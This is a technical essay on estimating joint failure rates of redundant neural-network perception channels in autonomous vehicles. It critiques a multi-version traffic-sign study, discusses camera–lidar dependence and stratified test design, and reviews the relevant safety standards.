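Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, trained AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet on the same photographs of German traffic signs. AlexNet failed on 4.0% of the 12,630 test photographs, ResNet50 on 7.9% and LeNet on 7.0%. To study hardware faults and attacks, the researchers also made a damaged copy of each network by changing one weight in its first layer. The damaged copies failed on between 23% and 25% of the photographs.

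The voting rule depends on how many networks are running. With three, at least two must agree. With two, both must agree, or the system skips the decision. A single remaining network decides alone.

To measure dependence, Wen and colleagues divided the number of photographs that two networks both got wrong by the number that the less accurate one got wrong. The average over the three pairs, α, was 0.37. Their model treats all networks as failing at the average rate p of 6.3%, so a pair fails together on αp = 2.3% of photographs, about six times the 0.4% expected under independence. For two networks with equal failure rates, the error correlation is

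φ = (α − p) / (1 − p)

which gives 0.33 here.

Their result for three undamaged networks can't be right. They calculate that the majority vote fails on 1.1% of photographs, but a majority vote fails whenever any two networks fail, so it can't fail less often than one pair does, which is 2.3% by their own estimate. The formula they applied multiplies one term by p once too often. The version they quote earlier in the paper is

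3αp(1 − α) + α²p

and gives 5.3%, which is worse than AlexNet alone. The error also explains an odd entry in their results, where three damaged networks are more reliable (0.927) than two damaged networks with an undamaged one (0.816). The corrected figure for three damaged networks is 0.799.

Wen and colleagues conclude that two networks can be more reliable than three if the system may safely skip a decision. The correction strengthens this conclusion for undamaged networks, since a pair gives a wrong answer on at most 2.3% of photographs. But the pair skips about 8% of them, and the calculation counts every skip as a success, even though a car may not be safe if it skips a decision about a stop sign.

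The calculation uses one α for all photographs, but α could be much higher for blurred or distant signs than for clear ones. Wen and colleagues also apply it to damaged networks, although they measured it on undamaged ones. When they raised α from 0.1 to 1, the reliability of a three-network system fell by about 26%.

### Restarting networks in a driving simulator

Wen and colleagues also tested a three-network system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks were three sizes of the same object detector, YOLOv5. During each drive of about 30 seconds, the researchers damaged the networks one after another, on average after eight seconds. In half the drives, the system restarted a randomly chosen network from a clean copy every three seconds, a process they call rejuvenation.

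On eight routes with five drives each, the car never collided when the system restarted its networks, and collided in 33 of 40 drives when it didn't. Even if the 40 drives were independent, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 7%.

These drives test a different kind of failure from the kind that hard inputs cause. The researchers damaged each network separately, and a restart repairs that damage. If three undamaged networks all miss the same dark lorry, restarting them won't help. The experiment included no drives with a single network, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from redundancy and how much from the restarts. Wen and colleagues list the results by route and acknowledge that they didn't fully account for changes in traffic and environment.

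### Cameras and lidar

All the channels in both systems use camera images. Different sensors ought to fail more independently, and some designers assume they do. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calls a camera subsystem independent of one with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and multiplies their failure probabilities. Gottschalk and colleagues warn against assuming independence even with different sources of data, although they didn't test such sensors.

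Two studies measured how conditions affect camera and lidar detectors separately. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) compared one detector of each kind by mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detection. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) studied which pedestrians several detectors miss in nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings.

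| Condition | Camera detectors | Lidar detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Night | score falls from 66.8 to 41.7 on nuScenes | score rises by about 3% |
| Rain | score falls by about 6% | score falls by about 6% |
| Distant pedestrian | more misses | less affected |
| Partly hidden pedestrian | many more misses | more misses |
| Pedestrian not moving | no such effect reported | more misses |

The camera and lidar complement each other at night, because the lidar doesn't need daylight. Rain and hidden pedestrians are a greater concern, because both sensors do worse with them. But neither study counts the objects that both kinds of detector missed. In rain, the camera might miss distant cars while the lidar misses wet black ones, in which case few of the misses would coincide, or both might miss the same pedestrian behind road spray.

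Experiments with artificial faults also can't show how often cameras and lidar are degraded at the same time on a real road, because the experimenter chooses how badly to degrade each sensor. For example, *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) covered camera images with patterns of dirt and deleted random lidar points to test how well a network that combines both sensors performs.

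Engineers can list the conditions to check. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel (2023) applied HAZOP, an established method for finding hazards systematically, to look for conditions that may degrade both sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds calibration faults, which can occur even in good weather and in which each sensor appears healthy but their measurements no longer line up. Berk et al. (2018) identified the statistical dependence between different sensor technologies as a problem that engineers had not fully solved. To solve it, engineers would need to count joint misses under each condition.

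### Dividing a test between strata

Suppose a tester can run the two hypothetical pedestrian detectors on at most 10,000 labelled images. One image in a thousand is hard, and the detectors fail together on 40% of hard images and 0.04% of ordinary ones. A random sample would contain about 10 hard images. The tester can collect more, but has to decide how many.

If stratum s has share w_s and the tester runs n_s images from it, the variance of the estimated overall joint failure rate is

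Σ w_s² σ_s² / n_s

where σ_s = √[p_AB(s)(1 − p_AB(s))] is the standard deviation of the joint failure indicator in the stratum. One more image from stratum s reduces this sum by about w_s² σ_s² / n_s². As long as this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the tester gains by moving an image there. The best allocation makes the reductions equal, so n_s has to be proportional to w_s σ_s.

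For ordinary images, w_s σ_s is 0.999 × 0.0200 = 0.01998. For hard ones, it is 0.001 × 0.49 = 0.00049. The hard stratum therefore gets 2.4% of the test images, or about 240, which is 24 times its share in actual use.

| Hard images out of 10,000 | Standard error of the overall rate | 95% margin for the rate on hard images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000253 | ±30 points |
| 240 | 0.000205 | ±6 points |
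| 1,000 | 0.000211 | ±3 points |
| 5,000 | 0.000283 | ±1.4 points |

I would choose 1,000. Compared with the best allocation, this makes the overall rate only 3% less precise and the rate on hard images twice as precise.

A safety case may need that extra precision because the overall rate is seldom its only claim. The same car may encounter hard images all night, and its maker may want to sell it in a darker region, where the rate on hard images gets a larger weight. The tester may also want the most precise estimate of expected harm. If a joint failure on a hard image does ten times the damage of one on an ordinary image, the term for hard images becomes ten times larger and the rule assigns them about 1,970 images.

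*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler rule, dividing test time among conditions in proportion to how often each occurs. In its example, an engineer needs 19.2 million hours of error-free driving to be 95% sure that a sensor makes less than one safety-relevant error in ten million hours. It snows 5% of the time in the example, so 0.96 million of those hours must be in snow.

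Proportional testing gives the correct average without any weights, but it can leave a rare condition almost untested. By the same calculation, 0.96 million hours without an error show only that the error rate in snow is below one in 500,000 hours, which is 20 times the target rate. Berk and colleagues note that it would be ideal to learn the error rate for each weather condition separately, so that the results would apply in other regions, but they leave the method to others.

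The rule for the best allocation uses σ_s, which the tester doesn't know before the test and has to estimate from earlier data. If a small first test finds no joint failures in a stratum, the estimated σ_s is zero and the rule assigns that stratum no further images. The tester should use a cautious upper estimate instead. The rule also divides each stratum's term by the square root of its cost per image. If an image from one stratum costs 25 times as much as an image from another, the ratio of images from the first to images from the second is a fifth of what it would be at equal cost.

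Conditions can do more damage together than separately, so a tester may want a separate stratum for each combination. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated drive at night in the rain, with a parked ambulance blocking part of the view, in which perception was so late and unstable that the car was potentially unsafe. But five conditions with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 images would provide fewer than ten for each on average. The tester has to merge most of the combinations and keep separate only those in which both channels are likely to be weak.

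### Inputs that fit no stratum

A tester who lists conditions in advance will leave some out, such as a mattress on the road or smoke from a field, so the weights won't add up to 1. The tester can put everything else into a remainder stratum, but may have too few examples to measure its joint failure rate.

The tester can still bound the remainder's effect on the joint failure rate by bounding its share of actual use. To do this, they take a random sample of inputs from real driving and have people assign each to a stratum. If all n inputs fit, the share that doesn't fit is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 inputs. In the worst case, both detectors fail on every input in the remainder, which adds at most 0.0003 to the known joint failure rate of 0.0008. If two of the 10,000 inputs fit no stratum, the limit is about 0.0006. Reducing the worst-case addition to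 a tenth of the known rate would take about 37,500 inputs, all of which would have to fit.

These inputs take less work to label than test images because labelling them requires only judging the conditions, not marking pedestrians. But they have to be independent, and ten thousand frames from one afternoon provide little information about winter.

When the strata include only the kinds of input people happened to see, the Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next input will be of a new kind. This is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. If 12 kinds of scene each occur only once among 10,000 random images, about 0.12% of future images will be of a new kind.

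A test's rules can also exclude inputs. *Far3Det* (2022), a study of long-range detection, found that 15.6% of the labelled objects in nuScenes have no lidar points, and the standard evaluation leaves these out. Some are hidden behind other objects, but about a third (5.4% of all objects) are in plain view, often too far away for the laser to return a signal. A lidar detector has almost no data on these visible objects, so nearly every camera miss is a joint failure. If the camera missed 40% of them, the two sensors would fail together on another 2.2% of all objects, none of which the standard evaluation would count.

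### Joint rates by condition in place of one beta factor

Fitting a beta factor, β, to the two pedestrian detectors over all images gives about 1.9%. Engineers would then estimate the joint failure rate as βp + p², where p is each network's failure rate. The table shows the results of using the same β for cars that encounter hard images more or less often.

| Share of hard images | Each network fails | Both fail | Estimate from β |
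|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1% | 0.0205 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 0.0248 | 0.0044 | 0.0011 |
| 5% | 0.0440 | 0.0204 | 0.0028 |

The estimate is right only for the mix of images on which the tester fitted β. It is twice the true rate for a car that never meets hard images, and about a seventh of the true rate for one that meets them 5% of the time. The estimate is therefore dangerously low where the second network helps least. A larger β would prevent this underestimate but would make the pair look useless on ordinary roads.

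A table of joint failure rates by condition avoids this. For the test with 1,000 hard images, it might look like this:

| Condition | Share of use | Images tested | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Joint failure rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 9,000 | 180 | 180 | 4 | 0.01% to 0.11% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 37% to 43% |
| Fits neither | at most 0.03% | 0 | – | – | – | 0% to 100% |

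The best estimate of the overall rate is 0.00084, and adding up the upper limits gives about 0.0019. Most of the 0.0019 comes from ordinary images, whose rate is very uncertain because it is based on four failures. This is why the allocation rule assigns so many images to that group. An engineer with a different mix of roads can replace the shares and keep the rates, provided the hard images from those roads are of the same kind.

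The shares need confidence intervals too. If the tester estimated the hard share from 10 hard images in a sample of 10,000, the true share could be from 0.05% to 0.18%. The contribution of hard images to the overall rate would then be uncertain by a factor of nearly two in either direction, even though the test measured their joint failure rate to within 3 points.

For a moving car, it also makes sense for the table to count whole encounters with a pedestrian, with one row per condition. Berk and colleagues point out that an error in one measurement cycle usually does no harm, because driver assistance systems react only to information that persists over several cycles, so they use the rate of several errors in a row. Suppose two detectors both miss the same person on 40% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance that both miss the person on ten given frames in a row would be about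 1 in 10,000. If each joint miss is followed by another 95% of the time, the chance is about one in four.

Unlike a single β, such a table also lets designers respond to each condition separately. They could let the car drive normally where joint failures are rare, slow it down in rain, and add a different sensor or a human driver where both networks are usually wrong.

### What the standards ask for

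Engineers who follow IEC 61508, whose second edition appeared in 2010, still arrive at a single β. Berk and colleagues think that ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, does not directly apply to testing machine vision, where a sensor can fail even when nothing in it is broken.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers that kind of failure, and Zendel uses the standard's definition of a hazard. Developers following the standard identify triggering conditions, which are circumstances such as low sun that can set off dangerous behaviour, and evaluate how the system responds to them. They also look for dangerous scenarios that nobody knows about yet. Triggering conditions would make natural strata, and the unknown scenarios correspond to the remainder. For two channels, the developer would have to record how each channel responds to each condition, as well as how the complete system responds.

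Newer documents cover AI specifically. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers functional safety and AI in all industries, but it is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

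Jaß and Thomas report that the 2023 railway software standard EN 50716 discusses the difficulties of machine learning but has no detailed requirements for it. They expect systems with several networks to make certification easier once engineers better understand how differently the networks behave. A good first step would be to count how often two of the three networks lose the track in their own tagged images of tunnels, snow and night.
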